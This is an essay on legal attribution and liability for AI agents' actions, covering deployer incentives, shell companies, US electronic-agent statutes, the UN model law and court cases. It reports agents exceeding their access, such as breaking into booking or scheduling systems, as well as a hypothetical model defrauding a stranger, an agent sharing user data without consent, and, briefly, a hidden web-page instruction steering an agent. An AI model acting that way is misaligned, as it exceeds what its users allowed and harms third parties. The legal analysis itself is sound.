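# Making deployers answer for what their AI does: attribution rules and their effect on safety

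## How attribution is meant to make deployment safer, and how thin capital defeats it

An attribution rule is a legal rule that determines whose act an AI system's output counts as. Businesses now use AI systems to deal with outsiders, including to answer customers, agree prices, place orders and log into other companies' computers. Under present law, these systems own nothing and can't be sued, so when one makes a bad promise or does damage, a statute or a judge has to attribute what happened to a person or a company. Several laws and rulings attribute it to whoever deployed the system. Part of the case for doing so is that a business that must pay for what its AI does has reason to choose the system carefully, restrict its access and monitor it. This incentive depends on the business being able to pay. A company with little money has little to lose, and deployment may shift towards companies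 from which nobody can collect.

The example here is an invented freight broker, a company that finds trucks for other companies' cargo. Its AI agent quotes prices to shippers, bargains with truckers and books unloading slots at port terminals, and no employee reads each message before it goes out. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) distinguishes AI "copilots", which produce content on request, from "autopilots", which plan and take actions towards a goal with little human involvement. The broker's agent is an autopilot. The company that built the underlying model is the developer. The broker is the deployer because it uses the system for its own purposes, and it would still be the deployer if it had built the model too. A shipper who types a request into the broker's website is a user. The EU's AI Act draws much the same distinctions. It defines a deployer as someone "using an AI system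 under its authority" and calls whoever develops a system and puts it on the market a "provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*).

The people harmed by an AI system can range from those who chose to use it to those who do not know it is being used. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in the treatment. Similarly, the shipper chose to deal with the broker, but the port terminal may not even know that the broker uses an agent.

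### Whose act it was, and who must pay

Suppose the agent, looking for an unloading slot, gets into a terminal's scheduling system and disables it for several days. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a smaller case from Australia. A user wanted to get into a fitness class that was already full, and the user's agent allegedly broke into the booking software and gave the user another customer's place.

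Whether the intrusion was the broker's act and whether the broker owes the terminal money are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the other. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call tying every AI action to some human principal "thin" identification. They treat it as a necessary first step, after which the law may or may not hold that human liable.

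The truckers who sit idle outside the closed terminal have lost income, but nobody has injured them or damaged their property, and US negligence law mostly gives no claim for such "pure economic loss". Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), illustrates the rule with *Ultramares v. Touche*, in which accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, a lender relied on it, and the court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Ramakrishnan then imagines a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. Under the standard doctrine, the stranger has no negligence claim against even a careless developer, and so would go unpaid even if everyone agreed whose model it was.

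A duty to pay can also arise without any attribution. In another of Ramakrishnan's cases, a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer has connected it to an unreliable database. A court might not call that answer unreasonable if a person with the same information had given it. The developer can still owe damages for its own carelessness in supplying the database.

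With contracts, the two questions are nearly the same. If the agent accepts a trucker's price and the acceptance counts as the broker's, the broker has a contract and must perform it or pay damages.

Three legal routes can make a person or company liable for an AI system's output. Contract statutes treat messages sent by software as messages of the business that uses it. American statutes call such software an electronic agent, and a 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade-law commission, covers computer systems that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as an employer pays for an employee's wrongs at work, and some scholars want to apply it to AI agents. Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, so it can reach the developer,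 sometimes without a court having to decide whose act caused the harm.

Legislatures can also divide liability among developers and deployers. Colorado did so in 2026 for discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the state's law assigns each party a share in proportion to its fault.

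### Care and activity level

Even when the agent's act counts as the broker's, whether the broker pays for the harm depends on the liability standard. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays regardless of the care it took.

Negligence and strict liability both give a solvent company reason to be careful, but they differ in how they affect the amount of the risky activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the classic account. Drivers who take due care are not liable under a negligence rule, so they decide how far to drive by considering only what the trip is worth to them. Careful drivers still have accidents, and every extra mile adds to the expected number of injured pedestrians. Because pedestrians bear that harm, people drive too much. Under strict liability the driver pays for each accident, and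 so also weighs the expected cost of the extra mile.

For a business, the effect works through prices. Under a negligence rule, a careful taxi driver has no liability costs, so in a competitive market fares do not cover the harm to pedestrians, and passengers take too many rides. Strict liability adds the cost of the expected harm to the fare. Similarly, if the broker supervises its agent properly and owes nothing for the accidents that remain, its fees will leave out the expected damage to port terminals, and shippers will buy more AI-handled bookings than they would if the fees included it.

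Shavell gets this result by assuming that only the injurer can affect the risk. But terminals can also reduce it by securing their own software, and pedestrians by staying home. When both sides affect the risk, strict liability with a defence for the victim's carelessness restrains the injurer's activity but not the victim's, and negligence does the reverse. Shavell proves that no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right. Strict liability then makes sense where restraining the injurer matters more. The argument is also weaker for customers than for strangers. If shippers knew exactly how risky each broker's agent was, they would count the risk as part of the price, and the choice of rule would not change the outcome. A terminal that never chose the broker cannot account for the risk this way, because it has no price to adjust.

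How far negligence law ignores activity is disputed. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for frontier AI, argues that negligence law covers only precautions, not the decision to carry on a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat releasing a dangerous model as itself a failure of care. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), where Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. His reply seems right about a developer's single large decision to release a model, but it helps less with how much a deployer uses its agent. Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury blame a trucker for taking a longer, prettier road. A jury is just as unlikely to find the broker careless for letting a well-supervised agent take its ten-thousandth booking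 of the month.

Courts may not impose strict liability in any case. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they are unlikely under current law to impose it on AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and an agent that every freight broker runs would be common. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) argues against the second requirement. Even product liability, which American lawyers call strict, has moved towards negligence in claims about a product's design or warnings, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could also leave potential victims worse off, if the cost of insuring themselves against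 injury rose by more than the added safety was worth to them.

### What a company with few assets does

All of this depends on the defendant paying. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how such a party behaves, starting from the observation that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

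Let x be what the deployer spends on care, p(x) the chance of harm given that spending, and H the size of the harm. Under strict liability a deployer with ample assets chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)H

which is also the total cost to society of precautions and accidents together. Its own interest and everyone else's point to the same choice. A deployer whose assets, A, are smaller than H can lose only A, so it minimises

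x + p(x)A

and the harm beyond A drops out of its reckoning.

In this example, the harm is $10 million if the broker's agent brings down a terminal. Without special precautions, the chance of this over a year is 10%. For $200,000, the broker can have people test the agent, restrict its access and monitor it, which lowers the chance to 2%. We assume for now that this money comes from outside A, for instance from an owner's personal funds.

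With ample assets, the broker expects to lose $1 million if it takes no care (10% of $10 million) and $400,000 if it does (the $200,000 precaution plus 2% of $10 million), so it takes care. If the broker has only $1 million in assets, its expected cost is $100,000 without care (10% of $1 million) and $220,000 with it ($200,000 plus 2% of $1 million). It therefore doesn't take care, although the $200,000 precaution would prevent $800,000 of expected harm. Care cuts the broker's chance of losing all its assets, A, by eight percentage points, so the precaution is worth its cost to the broker only when 8% of A exceeds $200,000, that is, when A exceeds $2.5 million.

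Thin capital also distorts the decision whether to deploy at all. Suppose the agent would earn the broker $300,000 a year before the costs of care and accidents. Even careful deployment costs society $400,000, so the agent should stay off, and a fully solvent broker facing strict liability would leave it off. The broker with $1 million switches it on, skips the precautions and comes out $200,000 ahead on average. Outsiders bear an expected $900,000 of harm that the broker will never pay for, which makes the net loss to society $700,000.

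Shavell finds that a company needs somewhat less wealth to have reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability, which runs against the usual argument for strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes due care escapes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. If a court would regard the $200,000 precaution as reasonable care, the broker compares $200,000 with 10% of A, and taking care is cheaper once A passes $2 million. The table uses the same figures for four sizes of company.

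| Broker's assets | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Deploys without care; gains $200,000; society loses $700,000 | Deploys without care; gains $200,000; society loses $700,000 |
| $2.2 million | Deploys without care; gains $80,000; society loses $700,000 | Deploys with care; gains $100,000; society loses $100,000 |
| $4 million | Deploys with care; gains $20,000; society loses $100,000 | Deploys with care; gains $100,000; society loses $100,000 |
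| $10 million or more | Does not deploy | Deploys with care; gains $100,000; society loses $100,000 |

Strict liability does better than negligence only in the bottom row, where the broker can pay for the whole harm. On these figures, a broker with more than $5 million to lose keeps the agent switched off under strict liability. A broker with between $2 million and $2.5 million takes less care under strict liability than under negligence, and for the poorest company the choice of rule makes no difference.

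The assumption about where the $200,000 comes from matters more in theory than it does here. If a company pays for care out of its own cash, victims can no longer claim that cash after an accident, so they in effect subsidise the precaution. Economists have shown that a company in this position can even take too much care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, a judgment-proof party takes more of it under strict liability than under negligence, the opposite of Shavell's ranking. For the broker, the correction only lowers the strict-liability threshold from $2.5 million to $2.45 million, which is still above the negligence rule's $2 million.

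Such a company won't fix the problem by buying insurance either. At a 2% risk, a fair premium for $10 million of cover is $200,000, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses that the $1 million broker would never have borne. Shavell shows that even a risk-averse party will rationally go without insurance if its assets are below some level. The law can require insurance or minimum assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines both remedies and their drawbacks.

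Whether a company has "few assets" depends on the harm it could cause, so even the largest AI companies can be judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. A $10 million safety programme would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, a $50 million programme would cut it to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme to 0.1%. Under the formula, the developer buys only the $10 million programme, because the next one would cost another $40 million and save it an expected $25 million, even though the expected saving to society would be $1 billion. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives better incentives in such cases, because added precautions at least improve the developer's odds of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

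A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives three main reasons why frontier AI firms underinvest in safety: the judgment-proof problem, competitive racing and slow regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a proposal for model legislation from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, partly because no deployer or insurer could absorb the harm. Holding a developer liable instead of the freight broker would enormously increase the assets available to pay for damage, but in the worst cases the damage would still exceed them.

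### Companies that are poor and companies that arrange to be

Shavell's 1986 model takes a company's assets as given. The broker might be a two-year-old business with $1 million in the bank because that is all it has managed to raise. But company law also lets a rich owner deliberately set up a company with few assets.

Deployers can defeat the attribution rule by using limited liability. A company is a legal person separate from its owners, and if it cannot pay its debts, the owners ordinarily lose only what they put into it. Suppose the broker has $20 million. It forms a subsidiary, gives it $1 million, and has it run the agent. The subsidiary is a shell entity, a company with few assets that exists to keep losses from reaching its owner. When the agent brings down the terminal, the attribution rule works as its drafters intended. The intrusion counts as the subsidiary's act, and the subsidiary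 owes $10 million, but it has only $1 million, so it pays that and closes.

Under strict liability, the $20 million broker would have left the agent off and earned nothing from it, so using the shell adds an expected $200,000. Under negligence, it could have deployed the agent carefully in its own name and kept $100,000, so using the shell adds only $100,000. On these numbers, the stricter rule doubles the reward for setting up the shell, which is a problem for anyone hoping to make deployers more careful by increasing their liability.

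A shell company costs little to set up. Shavell noted in 1986 that American state laws typically set no minimum capital for forming a company, and that Kentucky had repealed a requirement of just $1,000. Shell companies may be unusually well suited to deploying AI, because a company that deploys an agent may need little more than an account with a developer, while a trucking company has to own or lease trucks.

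Courts can pierce a shell company's corporate veil, making its owners, who may be a parent company, pay its debts. In Shavell's analysis, this reduces risk to the extent that the owners have assets of their own at stake and can control what the company does. A parent that set up the subsidiary and chose its agent would meet both conditions. But courts require more than thin capital before they pierce the veil. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a well-known New York case about a taxi fleet that its owner had split among separate companies, the court refused to do so on that ground alone. Limited liability doesn't shield people from claims over their own wrongs, so the terminal could still sue a manager at the parent who had personally and carelessly given the agent its access, if it could prove that.

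A business can keep assets out of accident victims' reach by borrowing, as well as by splitting itself up. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) models this. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy an asset that holds its value, and the business will bring in a further $200. If the lender takes the asset as security, the lender collects first after an accident and the victims can reach only the $200. If the victims ranked ahead of the lender, they could reach the whole $500. With a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 accident, the secured loan makes the entrepreneur $30 better off on average, and the victims $30 worse off, compared with putting the victims first.

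Up to this point the borrowing does no harm to safety, and it even helps. Suppose the entrepreneur could cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% through effort they would give up $18 to avoid. With the secured loan, the entrepreneur still has $200 to lose, so the effort reduces their expected loss by $20 and they make it. A lender who ranked behind the victims would want about 11% interest to cover the risk. That would shrink the entrepreneur's stake to $167, and the same effort would reduce their expected loss by only $16.70, so they wouldn't make it. Borrowing harms safety when the entrepreneur also borrows against the $200 and spends or hides the cash, because they then have nothing left for victims to take and no reason to make the effort.

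Individuals plan this way too. In a 2003 survey that Che and Spier cite, 35% of people with more than $1 million in personal assets had an asset-protection plan, against 17% in 2000. Reputation may hold some firms back: Ramakrishnan quotes a review of studies that found the reputational damage from a lawsuit to be a stronger deterrent than the money. That protects people who deal with a broker whose name customers know, but it offers much less protection against a subsidiary that nobody had heard of before the accident and that its owner can replace afterwards. For a terminal seeking damages, the struggling two-year-old business and the $20 million broker's subsidiary are equivalent defendants, since each has $1 million in the bank and an agent that the law treats as its own.

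## Contracts made by software: US electronic-agent statutes and the 2024 UN model law

When the freight broker's AI agent accepts a trucker's price, nobody at the broker has read the offer. A contract generally requires two parties who each meant to make a bargain, so someone could object that nobody meant to make a deal between computers. Companies already faced this objection in the 1990s, when a carmaker's computer might order parts from a supplier's computer whenever stock ran low, and online bookshops confirmed orders that no employee had seen. American legislatures answered it around 2000 with statutes that treat software as a tool of whoever uses it, and those statutes are the starting point for AI agents today.

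The main US electronic-agent statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model text that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for the states to enact. Gabriel (2000), who sat on the drafting committee, reports that 23 states had enacted it by December 2000. Now 49 states and the District of Columbia have, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The exception, New York, has its own electronic-signature law.

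UETA is deliberately narrow. It stops people from challenging a contract merely because it is electronic, and it leaves the rest of contract law alone. It applies only between people who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. It covers the broker's truckers and shippers. It does not help the port terminal with the intrusion, because breaking into a scheduling system is not a transaction.

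### The agent as a tool

UETA's definition of an electronic agent covers any program or automated tool that starts a transaction or answers a message on its own, without human review. A website's checkout fits, and Proskauer thinks AI agents arguably do too. In their official comments, the drafters reason that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. They had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they also foresaw software able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

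Dahiyat (2020) would set one standard of responsibility for software that acts autonomously and unattended, and another for software that acts automatically under human supervision. UETA applies a single rule to both, which has a safety advantage because a lighter standard for unattended software would let a deployer reduce its liability by removing the supervisor.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order or an acceptance, to a person if it was that person's act. According to the drafters' comment, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, so a purchase order that a company's computer issues by itself is the company's order. The comment adds that the rule prevents the order from being attributed to the machine instead of to "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the same company often programmed and operated the machine. Today a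 developer trains the model and the broker runs it, so the phrase could describe either of them. The act's introductory note says that the actions of these machines bind their user, which points to the broker.

The broker can still argue that the order was not its own act. Section 9 allows any kind of evidence on this question, and the drafters expected disputes over whether a hacker had sent a message. They did not address an outsider who hides an instruction on a web page that the broker's agent reads and follows. The resulting order comes from the broker's own software through its own account, without any break-in. Under the statute's reasoning about tools, the order probably counts as the broker's act.

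Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. It also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person. The drafters explain that the necessary human intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that the intentions behind the programming and the use may differ. For example, a developer could build a shopping tool that favours one retailer while its users believe it is looking for the best price.

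The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly says that a contract cannot be denied legal effect just because an electronic agent helped to make it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute does not define when an action is attributable. A TinyFish newsletter traces this gap to the Senate's report on an earlier version of the bill, which left attribution to existing common law. The gap matters little in most states, because E-SIGN lets a state that has enacted UETA apply UETA instead. It may matter in New York, whose own law has no provision on electronic agents.

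Some lawyers wanted more than this during the drafting. In *Spirits in the Material World*, Kerr proposed drawing on the law of agency, which governs people acting for others. Under that law, a principal can sometimes disown a deal that exceeded the authority the agent had, or appeared to the other side to have. TinyFish also describes a 1999 memorandum in which a working group proposed a compromise to UETA's drafters. The agent's operations would count as the user's acts, but the user would have defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation".

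UETA contains no such list. The last defence would have caused the most trouble, because some unpredictability is normal in a language model. A deployer could have used it after almost any bad deal, and the deployer with the most erratic system would have had the strongest case. The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take the opposite position. According to TinyFish's summary, they argue that contract law depends on what parties outwardly show, so a business that deploys an AI agent cannot escape a contract by saying it didn't know what the agent did.

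### Errors, and the reward for a confirmation step

Section 10 of UETA covers errors and garbled messages, and it has different rules depending on who slipped.

Suppose two companies have agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as repeating every order back before shipping. If only one follows it, and the other would have caught the error by following it too, the company that followed it can cancel. This applies to both human and machine errors.

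A separate rule protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with another party's software. Someone who means to order 10 boxes from a website but types 1,000 can cancel if the site gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The last condition rules out cancelling some purchases, such as information the buyer has already read, because the buyer can't give back the benefit of reading it.

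Under the act, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern every other error, including errors by an electronic agent itself, which the drafters call system errors.

A seller can avoid the special rule for individuals by adding a confirmation step, which the drafters say they meant the rule to encourage. They suggest a screen that sets out the order for the customer to approve, or a message that the customer must accept before the sale is final. Suppose a website's customers mistype the quantity in 100 orders a year, and each reversal costs $60 in shipping and restocking. Without a confirmation step, the seller could lose $6,000 a year. A screen that costs $1,000 a year to run and catches 90 of the errors saves the seller about $5,000, because the ten remaining customers no longer have a special right to cancel. The combined losses of the seller and customers, including the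 cost of the screen, fall from $6,000 to $1,600. The seller can't avoid the rule through its terms of sale instead, because section 10 forbids the parties to contract out of it.

The text gives sellers a stronger incentive to include a confirmation step than to make it a good one, because it requires only "an opportunity" to catch the error. Proskauer expects people who get used to an AI tool to start approving transactions without checking them carefully. A seller whose customers click through the screen without looking has still provided the opportunity.

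### The UN model law

The *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting* expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. It has legal force only where a legislature enacts it.

Under article 7, if the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does, that procedure applies. A booking platform's rules might provide that an acceptance counts as the broker's only if it carries the broker's digital key. If there is no agreed procedure, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The official guide, UNCITRAL (2025), lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need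 not have known about the system's individual steps.

This separates developer from deployer more clearly than UETA does. The guide assumes that many parties will use systems run by other companies, without full control over them. A broker that rents its agent is still the one using it to book trucks, so the booking is the broker's. The model law leaves the broker free to sue the company that supplied the system.

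Under article 7, a party cannot defeat attribution solely by showing that the outcome was unexpected. But the article leaves liability to other law, so a broker whose software agent accepts an absurd price may still have a defence based on mistake.

Article 8 of the model law gives businesses a defence against unexpected actions by their automated systems, though states can leave it out when they enact the rest. In principle, a business bears the risk of what its system puts out. But the other side cannot rely on an action if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the business did not expect it. According to UNCITRAL, the article covers programming errors, transmission errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result.

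Malfunction, hijacking and unpredictable operation thus return as possible defences, 25 years after the memorandum to UETA's drafters, but only against someone who noticed the mistake or should have. This largely answers the objection to allowing unpredictability as a defence on its own, because a deployer can't use its agent's erratic behaviour against a trucker who accepted an ordinary-looking offer in good faith.

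The condition about what the deployer could have expected is harder to defend. If the agent's supplier has warned the broker that the agent sometimes gets quantities wrong, a court might find that the broker could have expected the error. The broker would then lose the protection of article 8 even against a seller who saw the mistake and kept quiet. The guide notes that a user may not readily understand technical information about a system, which softens the condition a little. Domestic rules on mistake would also remain available.

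### Ordering 1,000 instead of 10

Suppose an employee tells the broker's agent to buy 10 container GPS trackers at $150 each, and the agent orders 1,000. The bill is $150,000 instead of $1,500. The supplier's software accepts the order, and the warehouse ships it.

Under UETA, the two electronic agents can form a contract without human review, and the order is the broker's. The special right to cancel does not apply, because it covers an individual's own error in dealing with another party's software, and this error came from the broker's agent. If the companies had agreed on a checking procedure and only the broker followed it, the broker might be able to cancel. Otherwise it has to rely on the law of mistake. American courts generally let one side out of a contract for its own serious mistake only if it meets two conditions. It must not have borne the risk of the mistake, and either the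 other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A court could well decide that a broker that gave its agent no spending limit had taken the risk.

Under the model law, the order is also the broker's, because the broker used the system to place it. In a country that has adopted article 8, the broker is not bound by the order if it could not reasonably have expected the error and the supplier should have recognised that. A supplier that has sold the broker ten trackers every spring for three years has reason to question an order for 1,000, but one that normally sells trackers by the thousand to customers it doesn't know has no such reason.

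The table compares this with other ways in which the wrong number could reach the supplier.

| What went wrong | UETA | UN model law |
|---|---|---|
| A person typed 1,000 on the supplier's website, which has no confirmation step | The person can cancel after prompt notice, if they return the goods and have had no benefit from them | Article 8 does not cover typing errors; an earlier UN convention does |
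| A person typed 1,000 and approved it on a confirmation screen | Ordinary law of mistake | Article 8 does not apply; other law decides |
| The broker's agent ordered 1,000 | Ordinary law of mistake | The supplier cannot rely on the order if both conditions of article 8 hold |
| The order changed from 10 to 1,000 in transmission, and only the broker ran an agreed check | The broker can cancel if the check would have alerted the supplier | Article 8 applies, unless the parties have agreed otherwise |

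The two texts treat an error by the deployer's own agent similarly. Both normally leave the loss with the deployer, except when the other side should have noticed the error. This gives the broker good reason to set a spending limit, which would cost it almost nothing and would have stopped this order.

The supplier still has to collect payment. UETA counts a limited liability company as a person, so an order from the $20 million broker's subsidiary is the subsidiary's, not the parent's. But unlike the port terminal, the supplier chose to deal with this customer, and it can ask for payment, or a guarantee from the parent, before it ships $150,000 of trackers. Deployers that can't pay a judgment are therefore less of a threat to those who contract with them than to strangers.

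### *Quoine v B2C2*

Both texts leave hard cases to the law of mistake, which often depends on what one party knew about the other's error. When both parties use software, it isn't obvious whose knowledge counts. The leading judgment on this question is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2, a trading firm, used software to post offers automatically. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off the supply of outside prices. Quoine's software then wrongly treated some customers who traded on borrowed money as unable to cover their positions, and began buying ether on their behalf to close them. Almost the only offers left on the exchange were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the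 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had deliberately set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback for times when the software could not get enough market data.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that in Singapore a contract is void at common law if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. No human at B2C2 knew anything about the trades when they happened, so four of the five judges looked to the programmer's knowledge. They reasoned that a deterministic program generally does only what its programmer has set it to do, according to the law firm RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*.

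WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* sets out the majority's two-part test. The programmer must have known, or be taken to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and must have acted to take advantage of that mistake. The trial judge had considered only Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the software. The majority also considered the time from then until the contract was made, so a programmer who later learns that people are accepting a price by mistake, and leaves it in place, can't rely on having been innocent at the start.

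The majority found that Boonen did not have that knowledge. They also held that the mistake was of the wrong kind. According to Asia Law Network, the error was an assumption about how the platform worked, and Quoine's programmer was responsible for setting limits that would block trades at unprecedented rates. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that Quoine was liable to B2C2 for reversing the trades.

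Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would think, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. On that approach, B2C2 could not keep the windfall, whatever Boonen had in mind when he wrote the program.

The majority's result gives exchanges a strong incentive to refuse trades far from the last known price, a safeguard with which Quoine could easily have prevented the loss. An exchange that can undo bad trades has less reason to build it. However, Lord Mance's approach would stop traders from profiting by setting absurd prices and waiting for someone else's system to fail. The majority's test does so only if the programmer's knowledge can be proved.

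The dissent looks easier to apply to AI agents, because the majority's reasoning depends on tracing a program's behaviour to its programmer's choices. The engineers who trained the broker's model knew nothing about trackers or trucking, and the employee who wrote the agent's instructions may have no idea how it will bargain. A court would usually find that neither knew of a particular mistake, and the deployer whose agent exploited it would keep the gain. A test of what a reasonable trader would have recognised avoids this problem, and article 8 already has a version of it in the words "could reasonably be expected to have known". While drafting the model law, UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a system acts alone, but left the matter to judges.

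### Whether consumers should pay for their agents' errors

A freight broker can test its agent, cap the agent's spending and negotiate the rental terms. A consumer using an AI shopping service can do much less. In one of Proskauer's hypothetical examples, a user sets a limit of $100 and the tool buys shoes from Britain for £250. In another, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs. Both users are deployers because the agent is shopping for their purposes, and UETA would probably bind them to their contracts with the retailers. They could try to recover the money from the company that provides the agent, but Proskauer found that the terms of early agent products disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and even required the user to cover claims against the company.

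UETA's special protection for individuals mostly disappears when they use an agent. A man who mistypes a quantity on a retailer's website may be able to cancel, but if his agent makes the same error there, he has only the law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the act more generously, suggesting that people can avoid an agent's purchase whenever they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. That goes further than the text, which covers only an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. The reading has some support when the user mistypes an instruction to a shopping service, if a court regards the service as the company's electronic agent and not the user's, but it has none when the agent garbles a correct instruction.

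A retailer's confirmation screen is also less useful when software is responding to it. TinyFish describes a study in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent concluded that it had to share the user's data for personalised advertising, and agreed without checking with the user. An agent that misreads the quantity when it starts an order may likewise approve the wrong quantity on the confirmation screen.

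The company that supplies the agent can usually prevent these errors most easily. It sees mistakes across all its users and can protect them all with one correction. It can also put the confirmation step where a person will see it, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that suppliers of shopping agents already use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size. The retailer can query an odd order, but it does not know what the user asked for. The user knows that best, but would have to check every purchase to catch a rare mistake, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

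It makes sense, then, to hold the user to the contract if the retailer had no reason to suspect a mistake, and to make the agent's supplier reimburse the user. UETA does not do this, and the model law only leaves open the user's claim against the supplier. A legislature could extend the idea behind section 10 so that suppliers bear the cost of their agents' errors unless they gave users a fair chance to catch them.

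The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote UETA under an earlier name, is also considering who should bear losses from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2026) describes a fast-track project on the question with the American Law Institute. People who settle commercial disputes are pressing for rules on agents too. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* presents a paper by Bridget McCormack, the arbitration body's president, and the law professor David Hoffman, who argue that commerce by agents "needs legal infrastructure".

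Making suppliers pay would tempt some users who regret a purchase to blame the agent. But the supplier can record what the user typed and compare it with what the agent bought. A supplier that had shown the user the shoes, the price of £250 and a button to cancel would have a good defence, much as a website with a confirmation screen has under section 10. A supplier that had let the agent spend past a written limit of $100 would have to refund the difference or take back the shoes.

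## Courts and legislatures that reject the excuse that the AI did it

When a business's software agrees to a price, contract statutes bind the business to the deal. Many disputes over AI involve no deal, though. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong information, or an AI summary falsely links a company to fraud, the business that runs the system can reply that the AI did it. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have rejected versions of that excuse, and California has banned one by statute. A Chinese court accepted part of it. Even where the excuse fails, the injured party may still have to prove carelessness, and a jury may assign part of the damages to someone other than the deployer.

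### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, travellers who had already flown could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew at the full fare and applied for a partial refund six days after booking. Air Canada refused, though one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

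Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which makes a business pay for careless false statements. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

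Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He found this remarkable. He considered the chatbot just part of the website, and the airline responsible for everything on it.

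That settled whose statement it was, but Rivers still had to find the airline careless. He did so on very little evidence, because Air Canada supplied no information about the kind of chatbot it used. He relied on the airline's failure to explain why its bereavement page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. An airline that had tested its chatbot on fare questions every week, and could produce the results, could have argued much more convincingly that it took reasonable care. Air Canada might also have had a contractual defence, but it relied on the terms of its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy.

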